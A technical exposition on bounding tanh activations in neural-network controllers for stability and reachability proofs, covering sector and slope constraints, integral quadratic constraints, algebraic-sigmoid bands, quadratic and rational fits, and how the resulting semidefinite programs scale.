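If the range from l to u contains zero but is not symmetric, the lower slope is the smaller of tanh(l)/l and tanh(u)/u. If the range lies entirely to one side of zero, the upper slope can be less than 1. For 0 < l < u, Fazlyab and colleagues use the sector [tanh(u)/u, tanh(l)/l], which is [0.48, 0.76] for the range from 1 to 2. They state the same formula for negative ranges, but the correct sector there is [tanh(l)/l, tanh(u)/u].

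These slopes all depend on the range of the neuron's pre-activation, so one has to compute that range before writing the constraint. For a question about output limits, interval bound propagation computes it from the given input set. A stability question has no given input set, because the goal is to find the set of safe starting states.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, avoid this circularity by assuming an interval for each first-layer pre-activation and checking it afterwards. They propagate the intervals through the later layers and compute a local sector for every neuron. They then use an SDP to search for an ellipsoid of states on which a quadratic Lyapunov function proves convergence. A second set of matrix inequalities keeps the ellipsoid within the region where the first-layer pre-activations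 stay inside their assumed intervals. A trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it, so the local sectors remain valid along the whole trajectory.

Widening the guessed intervals gives the ellipsoid more room but loosens the sectors, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of widths and keeping the one that yields the largest ellipsoid. For a network that balances an inverted pendulum, they used intervals from −0.1 to 0.1 in the first layer. On that range, the local sector for tanh is [0.997, 1], so the first layer is almost linear.

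### Sectors centred on an equilibrium

So far the equilibrium has been at zero. In a network with biases, a neuron's pre-activation at equilibrium is usually a nonzero value x*, with output y* = tanh(x*). A sector centred on the origin allows an interval of outputs at x*, not just y*. A stability proof based on that sector would therefore have to cover cases where the system is at the equilibrium but receives the wrong control input and moves away from it.

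An offset sector solves this by measuring both variables from the equilibrium. With Δx = x − x* and Δy = y − y*, it requires

(Δy − αΔx)(βΔx − Δy) ≥ 0.

At Δx = 0, this forces Δy = 0. The slopes are now those of chords, the straight lines that join (x*, y*) to other points on the curve. Take x* = 1 and inputs between −2 and 2. The chord to x = 2 has slope (0.964 − 0.762)/1 ≈ 0.20 and the chord to x = −2 has slope (0.762 + 0.964)/3 ≈ 0.58, so α is the smaller, 0.20. The value β = 1 is always valid, but the steepest chord gives a tighter bound. It is tangent to the curve at about x = −0.46 and has slope 0.82. The offset sector is therefore [0.20, 0.82]. Any straight line through (1, 0.762) with a slope in that range also satisfies the constraint.

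*Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (Pauli, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) studies controllers that must bring a system's output to a target value, which the operator can change. A new target generally moves the equilibrium and changes its pre-activations, so one has to recompute the local sectors and solve the SDP again. An exception is a network whose only input is the tracking error, the difference between the target and the output. This error is zero at equilibrium for any target, so the pre-activations and their sectors stay the same.

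### Two sectors for one neuron

A single sector has straight edges that meet at one point, whereas a sigmoid curves in opposite directions on either side of its centre. Newton and Papachristodoulou enclose the curve more tightly in the intersection of two sectors. They choose a number xₘ > 0 and centre one sector on the curve at xₘ and the other at −xₘ.

In the right-hand sector, the lower line passes through the point where the curve reaches the top of its output range, and the upper line touches the curve on the far side of zero. The left-hand sector is built the same way with the directions reversed. For xₘ = 1 and inputs between −2 and 2, the right-hand sector is the offset sector [0.20, 0.82] from the example above.

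The table shows which outputs each description allows on this range. All three enclosures also use the bound |y| ≤ 0.96 from interval propagation.

| Description | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 1.5 | Enclosed area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh itself | 0 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Global sector | 0 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.96 | 0 to 0.96 | 2.93 |
| Local sector | 0 | 0.24 to 0.50 | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.72 to 0.96 | 1.00 |
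| Two sectors | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.35 |

The two sectors together enclose about a third of the area of the single local sector. They are exact at their centres, x = 1 and x = −1, but no longer at zero. This doesn't affect a bound on the output, but a proof of convergence to x = 0 would need a further sector centred there, because the two sectors allow the neuron to output 0.05 at that equilibrium. Fazlyab and colleagues also suggest combining sectors and draw tanh inside the intersection of three.

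Adding the second sector doubles the number of sector inequalities, so the SDP takes more computation to solve. The two sectors together still admit functions other than tanh, such as the one formed by the line segments that join the points on the tanh curve at x = −2, −1, 1 and 2.

### Slope constraints

A sector fixes one point and compares the rest of the graph with it. A slope constraint compares any two points. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) both lie on the graph of a function whose slopes are between α and β, then

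(y − y′ − α(x − x′))(β(x − x′) − (y − y′)) ≥ 0.

In other words, every chord has a slope between α and β. The interval is [0, 1] for tanh and [0, ¼] for the logistic sigmoid. ReLU, softplus and the clipped line also have slopes between 0 and 1. The function x·sin²(x) satisfies the global sector but not this slope bound, because it falls on some intervals and rises with slope above 1 on others.

Within a single neuron, the two points can be its current state and its equilibrium. The slope constraint then becomes an offset sector [0, 1] that holds around every possible equilibrium. Pauli and colleagues use this to state a stability condition that covers all targets at once, but the condition is demanding because it must also hold for every starting state.

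Restricting the input range tightens a slope constraint much less than it tightens a sector. Between −2 and 2, the smallest slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(2) ≈ 0.07, reached at the ends, while the lower slope of the local sector is 0.48. The slope constraint is looser because it must also cover short chords in the tails, whereas the sector covers only chords from the centre, where tanh is steep.

The two points can also come from different neurons. If neurons i and j use the same activation function, (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ) lie on the same curve, even if the neurons are in different layers. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore impose the slope constraint on every pair of neurons. For tanh it is

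(yᵢ − yⱼ)((xᵢ − xⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

When two pre-activations are equal, this constraint reduces to −(yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ 0, so the outputs must also be equal. Separate intervals and sectors for the two neurons do not imply this. More generally, the neuron with the larger pre-activation has the larger output, and the outputs differ by no more than the pre-activations do. The constraint holds for any activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, but only if both neurons use the same function. In a network that mixes tanh with ReLU, it does not apply to a pair with one neuron of each kind.

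The optimiser gives each pair its own multiplier λᵢⱼ ≥ 0. The weighted sum of all the constraints is yᵀT(x − y) ≥ 0, where x and y now stand for the vectors of all pre-activations and all outputs. The matrix T has −λᵢⱼ in row i and column j, and each diagonal entry is the sum of the multipliers for that neuron's pairs. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave these constraints out, partly because there are so many pairs. Constraints between distant layers also destroy the sparse structure that their solver uses.

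### Why comparing two inputs to the network allows only diagonal multipliers

Some questions are about how far the output can move when the input changes. These need incremental constraints, which compare the network's values at two different inputs. Let Δx and Δy be the vectors of changes in all the pre-activations and all the outputs. Each neuron moves along its own curve, so Δyᵢ(Δxᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0 holds for each one. Multiplying these inequalities by λᵢ ≥ 0 and adding them gives

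ΔyᵀΛ(Δx − Δy) ≥ 0,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix with the multipliers λᵢ on its diagonal.

Pauli and colleagues restrict the multipliers to diagonal matrices. They report that replacing Λ with the matrix T from the previous section, which would bring in the pairs of neurons, is not valid, and they cite a counterexample from their own work on training robust networks. A 2019 paper by Fazlyab and others on the sensitivity of networks to their inputs had claimed that this replacement was valid.

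A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a change in the network's input moves one tanh neuron from 0 to 1 and another from 2 to 3. Both pre-activations change by 1. The first output changes by 0.76 and the second by only 0.03, because the second neuron is already close to its limit. With a multiplier of 1 on the pair, the proposed constraint reads

(Δy₁ − Δy₂)((Δx₁ − Δx₂) − (Δy₁ − Δy₂)) ≥ 0,

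but the left-hand side is 0.73 × (0 − 0.73) ≈ −0.53.

For a single input, the pair constraint compared two points on the curve, but here it compares two chords. Two chords of the same width can have very different heights, so knowing that each has a slope between 0 and 1 gives no such bound on the difference between them.

Adding large diagonal entries to the matrix does not fix the problem. Let the first neuron's input change very slightly near zero, where Δy₁ is almost equal to Δx₁, and let the second neuron's input change far out in the tail, where Δy₂ is almost zero. For a symmetric matrix with entry t in row 1 and column 2, every term except tΔx₁Δx₂ is then close to zero. If t is not zero, this term is negative for some choice of the signs of Δx₁ and Δx₂. So every off-diagonal entry has to be zero.

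The pair constraints of Fazlyab and colleagues are still valid for a single input. They also work in a stability proof if every pre-activation is zero at equilibrium, as in a tanh network without biases whose equilibrium is at the origin, because the changes from equilibrium are then the values themselves. Otherwise, diagonal multipliers are the safe choice. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (Shah and Cortés, 2025), for example, uses only diagonal multipliers in its incremental constraints.

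### Integral quadratic constraints

In a control loop, each neuron receives a sequence of inputs x(0), x(1), x(2), … and produces a sequence of outputs y(0), y(1), y(2), …. A static sector constraint imposed separately at each step also allows y(k) = g(k)x(k), where the factor g(k) can take any value between 0 and 1 at each step. A proof based on this constraint must therefore cover activation functions that change over time, even though the real one is fixed.

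An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) can take the past into account. It passes the signals x and y through a linear filter, a system with some memory that starts at zero. If r(k) is the filter's output at step k, the constraint is

Σ r(k)ᵀMr(k) ≥ 0, summed from k = 0 to N,

for a fixed symmetric matrix M. The name comes from continuous time, where an integral replaces the sum. Yin and colleagues use "hard" IQCs, which hold for every N. "Soft" ones only hold for the sum over the whole infinite signal. A static sector is the special case of a filter without memory, because an inequality that holds at each step also holds for the sum.

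Zames–Falb multipliers, named after the control theorists George Zames and Peter Falb, use the fact that the activation function is fixed and has bounded slopes. The simplest of them yields the "off-by-one" IQC, which relates each step to the one before. For a function that passes through the origin with slopes between m and L, it is

Σ (y(k) − mx(k)) · [(Lx(k) − y(k)) − (Lx(k−1) − y(k−1))] ≥ 0,

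again summed from 0 to N, with x(−1) = y(−1) = 0. The filter has to remember one number per neuron, the previous value of Lx − y. That adds one state per neuron to the stability analysis and makes the SDP larger.

For tanh, m = 0 and L = 1. With s(k) = x(k) − y(k), the constraint becomes

Σ y(k)(s(k) − s(k−1)) ≥ 0.

To see why it holds, note that both tanh(x) and x − tanh(x) increase with x. One can therefore write y as an increasing function of s, say y = h(s), with h(0) = 0. Let H(s) be the integral of h from 0 to s. Because h is increasing, H is convex, and because h(s) has the same sign as s, H is never negative. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

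h(s(k))(s(k) − s(k−1)) ≥ H(s(k)) − H(s(k−1)).

When we add these inequalities, the terms on the right cancel in pairs and leave H(s(N)) − H(0), which is nonnegative because H(0) = 0.

Only the sum has to be nonnegative, so individual terms can be negative. If the input is 2 and then 1, the first term is 0.964 × 1.036 ≈ 1.00 and the second is 0.762 × (0.238 − 1.036) ≈ −0.61, which gives a sum of about 0.39.

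Now suppose that the input is 1 at both steps, and the output is 0 at the first and 1 at the second. Each step satisfies the static sector constraint, but s falls from 1 to 0, so the terms are 0 and 1 × (0 − 1) = −1. The off-by-one constraint therefore rules out this sequence, which no fixed function could produce because the same input gives two different outputs.

The same proof works for a lag of two steps, three steps or more. One can combine the lags with weights hⱼ:

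Σ y(k)[s(k) − h₁s(k−1) − h₂s(k−2) − …] ≥ 0.

This holds whenever the weights are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. For odd functions such as tanh, weights of either sign are allowed if their absolute values add up to at most 1. Each choice of weights is a Zames–Falb multiplier. Setting all the weights to zero gives the static sector constraint summed over time, and setting h₁ = 1 and the rest to zero gives the off-by-one constraint. The full class also includes weights on future time steps, which generally require soft IQCs.

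ReLU, the clipped line and softsign also satisfy the off-by-one constraint for m = 0 and L = 1. A proof that uses it still covers many activation functions, but no longer covers factors that change abruptly over time. Yin and colleagues combine the constraint with local sectors, and they replace m = 0 with the smallest slope on the input range when that range is known.

### When a proof should cover many functions

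Covering other functions is a drawback for a tanh neuron, because the activation function is known exactly, but it is useful for parts of the control loop that are known less precisely. Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* that sector bounds can describe saturation and model uncertainty as well as activation functions. For example, a motor has a maximum torque, but its behaviour close to that limit may vary with temperature and wear. If measurements show that its response always lies in a certain sector, a proof for the whole sector covers this variation, which a proof for one exact curve would not.

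Yin and colleagues use these constraints for three components of their pendulum example. Local sectors describe the tanh neurons, and another local sector describes the motor, whose torque the model clips at 0.7 newton metres. The third component is gravity, which acts through sin(θ), where θ is the pendulum's angle. They write sin(θ) as θ minus a remainder, and describe the remainder with a local sector and an off-by-one IQC. For angles up to 0.73 radians, the remainder lies in the sector [0, 0.087] and has slopes between 0 and 0.255. The rest of the pendulum's own dynamics is linear. The sine function is known exactly, so the constraints are used here to make a nonlinear system tractable. The same proof would cover a pendulum whose gravity term differed slightly from a sine, as long as the remainder satisfied both constraints.

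The global sector also helps during training because it depends only on the activation function, while a local sector depends on the ranges of the pre-activations, which change whenever the weights do. Gu and colleagues use the global sector to derive a stability condition on the weights of a recurrent controller, and after each training step they move the weights back into a set that satisfies the condition.

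Junnarkar and colleagues extend this approach to recurrent equilibrium networks. They show that slope bounds and the stability condition together guarantee a unique output, which a sector constraint alone does not.

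## Can tanh be enclosed in a narrow band around a simpler curve?

Sectors have straight edges, so they leave a lot of empty space around tanh. One way to enclose it more tightly is to take a curve that has nearly the same shape and an exact polynomial encoding, and widen it just enough to contain tanh.

### A band around the algebraic sigmoid

The algebraic sigmoid s(x) = cx/√(1 + c²x²) is an obvious curve to start from. In July 2025 Detailleur and colleagues proposed describing a tanh neuron as s(x) plus an error δ, with δ as a lifting variable:

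x(y − δ) ≥ 0, (y − δ)²(1 + c²x²) = c²x², δ² ≤ Δ.

The first two constraints are the exact encoding of the algebraic sigmoid with y − δ in place of y, so they force y − δ = s(x). The third limits the size of the error δ. Together, the three constraints describe a band of constant height around s(x), which contains tanh if Δ is large enough.

They give no value for Δ, but it is easy to compute for their c = 1.171. For small positive x, tanh lies below s(x), because its slope at zero is 1 while the slope of s(x) is 1.171. The gap grows to 0.0444 near x = 0.43 and closes just below x = 1. Then tanh rises above s(x), and the gap reaches 0.0444 again near x = 2 before shrinking roughly like 0.36/x². The gap is the same size at −x as at x. The smallest valid Δ is therefore 0.0444², or about 0.00197, and 0.002 is a safe choice. Rounding down to 0.0019 would make the method unsound, because the band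 would miss parts of the tanh curve.

The two peaks are equal to three significant figures, so c = 1.171 is about as good as any value. A larger c raises s(x) for every positive x and enlarges the first peak, while a smaller c enlarges the second. For the logistic sigmoid, a rescaled tanh, the corresponding error is half as large, about 0.022.

The table compares the heights of the band and two sectors at several inputs. The band and the global sector also use the bound |y| ≤ 1. The local sector applies to inputs between −2 and 2 and uses |y| ≤ 0.964.

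| Description | x = 0 | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 1.5 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global sector | 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Local sector | 0 | 0.052 | 0.259 | 0.482 | 0.241 | not valid |
| Algebraic band | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.083 |

The band is much narrower for most inputs. Between −2 and 2 its area is 0.36, almost the same as the 0.35 of the two combined sectors, and the band also holds outside that interval. The local sector is narrower only for |x| below about 0.17 and near the ends of its range.

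### The trouble at the equilibrium

Because of the exception near zero, a stability proof that uses only the band cannot establish convergence. At x = 0 the constraints reduce to y = δ, so the band allows any output between −0.044 and 0.044, although tanh(0) = 0. A sector centred away from the equilibrium has the same limitation.

Adding the global sector constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 forces y = 0 at x = 0, where the constraint becomes −y² ≥ 0. It also narrows the band for inputs up to about 0.65, where s(x) + 0.044 lies above the line y = x. The band's height falls to 0.028 at x = 0.1 and to 0.039 at x = 0.5.

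The sector and band constraints together are still not enough to prove that a controller drives an unstable system to zero. In the earlier example x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x), the point x = 0.045, y = 0.009 satisfies the sector constraint. It also lies in the band, because s(0.045) is about 0.053, which is 0.044 above y. With that output the next state is 0.054 − 0.009 = 0.045, so the constraints allow the system to stay there forever. The band does prove that every trajectory starting between −4.69 and 4.69 ends up within 0.046 of zero. A local sector can then easily prove convergence to zero from there, because tanh lies in the sector [0.999, 1] for inputs between −0.05 and 0.05.

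There is a neater repair, which is to set c = 1. The hyperbolic sine, sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2, satisfies

tanh x = sinh x/√(1 + sinh²x),

so tanh is the algebraic sigmoid with c = 1, evaluated at sinh x instead of x. Since sinh x ≥ x for x ≥ 0, tanh never falls below x/√(1 + x²) there. The error now has a fixed sign, and its largest value is 0.074, near x = 1.6. One can therefore keep the two encoding constraints with c = 1 and add

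xδ ≥ 0, δ² ≤ 0.0055, y(x − y) ≥ 0.

The largest error is bigger than before, but it lies on one side only, so the band's height is at most 0.074 instead of 0.089. The band narrows much more near zero, because its lower edge x/√(1 + x²) and upper edge y = x both match tanh's value and slope at the origin. At x = 0.1 the edges are only 0.0005 apart. The band's area between −2 and 2 falls to about 0.23.

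In the example, these constraints are enough to prove convergence to zero without a local sector. For x > 0, the next state is at least 0.2x and at most (1.2 − 1/√(1 + x²))x. This upper bound is less than x when x² < 24, and negative states behave the same way, so every trajectory that starts between −4.90 and 4.90 converges. The true limits are very close to ±5.

### Do the neurons still need ranges?

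Detailleur and colleagues write that one advantage of the band over sector constraints is that it doesn't require propagating bounds from layer to layer, which makes the constraints simpler to set up. This is an advantage only over local sectors, since the global sector needs no bounds either, though it is far looser. The advantage matters in a stability proof because nobody has to guess the ranges first.

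The drawback is that the band does not narrow when a neuron's input hardly varies. In the pendulum example of Yin and colleagues, the first-layer pre-activations stay between −0.1 and 0.1. Over this range, the local sector is never more than about 0.0003 high, while the band with c = 1.171 is 0.089 high. If the ranges have already been computed, one can reduce Δ and choose c separately for each neuron. On this range the largest error is 0.017 with c = 1.171 but less than 0.0002 with c = 1.

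It is not yet clear how much the band helps in practice. Neither numerical example in the July 2025 paper contains a tanh neuron, and the paper leaves closer study of the band to a future publication. In the later paper with Wahby, Detailleur and colleagues drop the formula with δ. They say that approximate descriptions derived from the algebraic functions may make the analysis of tanh networks less conservative, and again promise a separate publication. Their newer, quadratic encoding of the algebraic sigmoid would also work for the band if y − δ replaced y, but each neuron would then need two lifting variables.

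### A quadratic fit with a certified error

If the ranges are known, even simpler curves will do. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, replace each activation function by a quadratic polynomial plus an error interval. For every neuron they compute a range from l to u for the pre-activation and fit g(x) = a₁x² + a₂x + a₃ to the activation function on it. They then find numbers d₁ and d₂ for which

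d₁ ≤ φ(x) − g(x) ≤ d₂ for all x between l and u.

They usually fit g by minimising the average squared error at ten evenly spaced points. They also sample the error φ − g to find its interval, but the largest error may fall between two sample points, so they limit how much the error can change from one point to the next. For tanh, this limit follows from the slope of tanh, which is always between 0 and 1, and the known limits on the slope of g over the range. They space the points closely enough to keep the change below 0.001, then widen the sampled error interval by 0.001 at both ends.

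For a tanh neuron with inputs between 0 and 2, the fit is about

g(x) = −0.279x² + 1.028x + 0.008,

and the error stays between −0.017 and 0.018. This enclosure is 0.035 high, less than half as high as the algebraic band. A Taylor expansion of tanh around x = 1, which they also consider, is off by 0.10 at x = 2. That agrees with their finding that the least-squares fit usually performs better.

The result is quite different for inputs between −2 and 2. Tanh is an odd function, so on a range symmetric about zero the quadratic and constant terms vanish, leaving the straight line y = 0.575x, with an error of up to 0.205. A cubic fitted to the same ten points would reduce the maximum error to about 0.05, close to that of the algebraic sigmoid. Kochdumper and colleagues use quadratics for simplicity and describe the extension to higher degrees as straightforward.

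They use the two inequalities for y − g(x) to push a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer, though one could also put the inequalities into an SDP, since both are quadratic. They represent the set as a polynomial zonotope, which consists of all the points a fixed polynomial formula gives when its parameters α₁, α₂, … and β₁, β₂, … each range from −1 to 1. The α's can occur in products and powers, so the set can have curved edges and need not be convex. Each β occurs in a single linear term and typically stands for an approximation error. Applying a quadratic polynomial to a polynomial zonotope gives another polynomial zonotope.

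Because different neurons share the same α's, the method tracks their dependencies. In the earlier example that subtracts one tanh neuron from an identical one, interval propagation allowed outputs between −1.52 and 1.52. Here each neuron becomes g(x) plus an error, and the two copies of g(x) cancel, leaving only the errors and a range of about ±0.12. The two copies of s(x) in the algebraic band with c = 1.171 cancel in the same way, and the resulting range is in principle slightly tighter, at ±0.089.

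The formula for the set gets longer with every quadratic step. For deep networks, Kochdumper and colleagues therefore suggest simplifying the set after each layer or switching to linear fits, which add no terms to the polynomial part. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers of ReLU neurons, they used quadratic fits in the first two layers and linear fits in the rest.

In the main tests, the method had to prove that a system run by a controller reaches a goal or avoids an unsafe region within a fixed time. It verified six of seven benchmarks with tanh controllers, in 1 to 8 seconds each. One of the six, a system with six state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, took 2 seconds, against 312 for POLAR and 1,512 for Verisig 2.0. Those two tools enclose sets with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a remainder interval. On the seventh,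 a two-dimensional system, the new method failed, while POLAR succeeded in 3 seconds. The comparison is somewhat rough because the other tools' times come from earlier publications, not from reruns on the same computer.

The enclosure's nonzero height at the equilibrium does little harm in these tests, because a goal region has a positive size and a small error at its centre need not prevent the proof. But a reachability proof of this kind covers a limited time and a given set of starting states, and does not show that the system settles afterwards.

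### Piecewise linear fits built from ReLUs

Wang and colleagues sketch another way to handle tanh, in which they divide the input range into segments and bound the function from above and below with piecewise linear functions. A ReLU network can represent any piecewise linear function exactly, so both bounds can be built from the quadratic encoding of ReLU. On a bounded range, adding segments can make the enclosure as narrow as desired. Wang and colleagues work out the construction for a clipped line but not for tanh.

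A modest version for tanh joins the points of the curve at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with straight lines and continues horizontally on both sides:

p(x) = −0.964 + 0.202·ReLU(x + 2) + 0.559·ReLU(x + 1) − 0.559·ReLU(x − 1) − 0.202·ReLU(x − 2).

For positive x, tanh bends downwards, so it lies above these lines, by at most 0.082. For negative x, it lies below them by at most the same amount. The constraints x(y − p) ≥ 0 and (y − p)² ≤ 0.0068 therefore hold for every input, including those beyond ±2.

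This enclosure is about as narrow as the algebraic band, but it needs four ReLUs for each tanh neuron. Each ReLU adds a lifting variable and three constraints, while the algebraic band needs only one lifting variable and three constraints in total. The error of a straight line between two points on a smooth curve grows with the square of the distance between them, so reducing the error to a quarter takes about twice as many segments. However, adding segments can make the error as small as desired, whereas a single algebraic sigmoid always differs from tanh by at least 0.044 at some input.

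The extra ReLU equations may also enlarge the relaxation gap while the added segments shrink the modelling gap.

### Rational functions

A rational function is a quotient of two polynomials, and it can follow tanh remarkably closely over a limited range. Newton, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of Rational Polynomial State Feedback Controllers*, give two examples:

r₁(x) = 4x/(x² + 4),

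r₂(x) = (1.7x³ + 22.7x)/(0.1x⁴ + 9.2x² + 22.7).

Between −2 and 2, r₁ is within 0.055 of tanh and r₂ is within 0.002. The single equation y(x² + 4) = 4x encodes r₁. Because x² + 4 is never zero, each x gives exactly one y, so no inequality is needed to select a branch. Adding an error δ with |δ| ≤ 0.002 to r₂ would enclose tanh on this range far more tightly than any of the other enclosures described here, although the equation then has degree five.

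The fit becomes poor outside the range. The function r₁ reaches 1 at x = 2 and then falls, to 0.8 at x = 4 and 0.38 at x = 10. The better fit, r₂, stays close to tanh for larger x than r₁ does, but it falls to 0.71 at x = 20. Both approach zero as x grows.

A rational function can't level off at −1 on one side and at 1 on the other, whatever its coefficients. For large |x|, it behaves like the quotient of its leading terms. If it approaches a finite limit on the right, the degree of the numerator is at most that of the denominator, so the limit on the left is the same. The algebraic sigmoid and softsign can have different limits because the first contains a square root and the second an absolute value, and √(x²) = |x| equals x on the right but −x on the left.

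### Training with a different activation from the start

All these enclosures are for tanh networks that already exist. A new network can use the algebraic sigmoid instead, and the important question is whether it would perform as well as a tanh network.

By a classical theorem, networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as desired if their activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. The algebraic sigmoid meets this condition, so in principle a network loses little by using it. But the theorem does not specify how many neurons are needed or guarantee that training will find good weights.

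The slopes give some reason for optimism about training, which adjusts the weights using derivatives and makes little progress when the derivatives are close to zero. At x = 5, the slope of tanh is about 0.0002, while that of the algebraic sigmoid with c = 1.171 is about 0.006, some thirty times larger. A saturated neuron should therefore recover more easily with the algebraic sigmoid. This argument rests on the formula alone, and only an experiment can show how the larger slope affects accuracy.

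Neither paper by Detailleur and colleagues contains such an experiment. They call networks with the new activations highly expressive and cite the properties these functions share with tanh and softplus. But in their examples, the algebraic sigmoid appears only as a damping force in a mechanical system. That system's controller combines two copies of the softplus substitute, with coefficients derived from a linear controller, and the one network they train uses ReLU.

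The 0.044 error does limit how much the output can change if someone replaces tanh in a finished network and keeps the weights. With one hidden layer, the output changes by at most 0.044 times the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. For 16 neurons with output weights of size 0.25, that is 0.18. A proof that the algebraic network stays within an output limit by a margin of 0.18 therefore also verifies that the original tanh network stays within that limit.

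The margin grows quickly with depth. In a second hidden layer, the weights scale the error from the first layer, and each neuron then adds up to 0.044 more. If the absolute weights into each later neuron and into the output add up to 4, the output could change by up to 4 × (4 × 0.044 + 0.044), or about 0.9. The actual change is likely to be much smaller because errors with different signs partly cancel, but this cancellation can't be assumed in a proof. A few more rounds of training after the replacement could restore the accuracy, and the exact encoding would then apply to the network finally used.

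Rational activations are also possible and have very simple exact encodings, but no nonconstant rational function is both bounded and never decreasing, as tanh is. A bounded rational function has the same limit on both sides, so it must decrease somewhere unless it is constant. The slope of r₁, for example, ranges from −1/8 to 1, so theorems that assume slopes between 0 and 1 do not apply to it.

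Newton and colleagues mention networks with rational activations as a promising combination of expressive power and structure. They support this with a diagram that places kinds of function by approximation power and complexity, but stress that it is conceptual and not based on measurements. Their own controller is a rational function of the state instead of a neural network. A polynomial controller tends to produce excessive control inputs far from the equilibrium, whereas the denominator of a rational controller can keep them bounded.

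## How do the constraints and the optimisation problem grow with the network?

A tight enclosure of a single tanh neuron is of little use if the SDP for the whole network is too large to solve. The SDP's size depends mainly on the number of variables and the degree of the constraints, and usually less on the number of constraints.

### Constraints per neuron

The table counts what each description needs for one neuron. "Extra variables" are variables other than the neuron's output y. The pre-activation x does not count as a variable because it is a linear expression in the previous layer's outputs.

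| Description | Inequalities | Equalities | Highest degree | Extra variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, exact | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Clipped line, exact, one cubic equation | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Clipped line, exact, nested ReLUs | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Algebraic sigmoid, exact, quartic | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Algebraic sigmoid, exact, with λ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Softsign, exact | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| tanh, one sector and output range | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
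| tanh, two sectors and output range | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| tanh, algebraic band, quartic | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| tanh, algebraic band with λ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| tanh, quadratic fit with error interval | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| tanh, fit built from four ReLUs | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Exact encodings need about as many constraints as sectors. For 100 neurons, the quartic encoding of the algebraic sigmoid has 200 constraints, while the version with λ and a sector with an output range each have 300. Every count in the table grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The differences in computation come from the quantities in the last two columns.

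Interval bound propagation can shrink the problem for some activations. If a clipped-line neuron's input always stays between −1 and 1, the single equation y = x can replace its whole encoding. If the input always exceeds 1, y = 1 can replace it. The algebraic sigmoid has no straight pieces, so all its neurons keep their constraints.

The input set adds little work. Fazlyab and colleagues describe a box with one quadratic constraint per input, which makes 784 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. Multiplying the box's inequalities in pairs would give over 1.2 million valid constraints for the same image, but in their computations the additional products did not tighten the bound. Output limits add more work because each flat face of the acceptable set requires its own SDP, so proving that a ten-class classifier's classification does not change requires solving nine SDPs.

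### The exception: slope constraints between all pairs

The number of slope constraints between pairs of neurons grows much faster. A network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 neurons and 79,800 for 400.

Each pair adds only one multiplier to the proof, but together these multipliers greatly increase the memory that most solvers need. Most solvers use interior-point methods, which solve a large system of linear equations at every step. With constant multipliers, the matrix of this system has one row and one column per multiplier. For 400 neurons with three constraints each, it has 1,200 rows and takes up about 12 megabytes. Including all the pairs raises that to 81,000 rows and about 52 gigabytes. Fazlyab and colleagues used a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, which this matrix alone would fill at about 250 neurons. They conclude that coupling all pairs is infeasible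 even for medium-sized networks.

Most of the pairs are unnecessary. In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues on ReLU networks, leaving out pairs of neurons within the same layer did not loosen the bounds, while including pairs from different layers tightened them considerably. A network with four layers of 100 neurons has 79,800 pairs, of which 60,000 are from different layers. Fazlyab and colleagues leave open how to predict which of these will help.

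### The size of the matrix

At relaxation order d, the list v in the SOS form vᵀQv contains every monomial of degree at most d. With two variables and d = 2, these are 1, x, y, x², xy and y², so Q has six rows.

For N variables, one can count the monomials by writing each as a row of d stars and N bars. The stars before the first bar give the power of the first variable, those between the first and second bars give the power of the second, and so on. Stars after the last bar are left over, which allows for degrees below d. Every monomial corresponds to exactly one such row, and a row is fixed by choosing which d of the N + d positions hold stars. The number of monomials is therefore

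C(N + d, d) = (N + d)! / (N! d!).

The polynomial has degree up to 2d, so it has up to C(N + 2d, 2d) coefficients. Each coefficient gives an equation that Q and the multipliers must satisfy. The numbers for N = 100 are as follows.

| Order d | Rows of Q | Coefficients to match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 5,151 |
| 2 | 5,151 | 4,598,126 |
| 3 | 176,851 | 1,705,904,746 |

Order 1 is easier to solve than its row in the table suggests, because each coefficient of a quadratic polynomial corresponds to a single entry of Q (or to two equal entries). The multipliers therefore determine the whole matrix, and the solver only has to find a few hundred numbers.

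From order 2 on, this is no longer true, because different matrices Q can give the same polynomial. The monomial xy, for example, is both x times y and 1 times xy. The solver then needs the coefficient equations, and its linear system has a row for each. With 4.6 million equations, storing that system in full would take about 170 terabytes. Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020), wrote that solvers of the time could not handle order 2 even when N was not very large.

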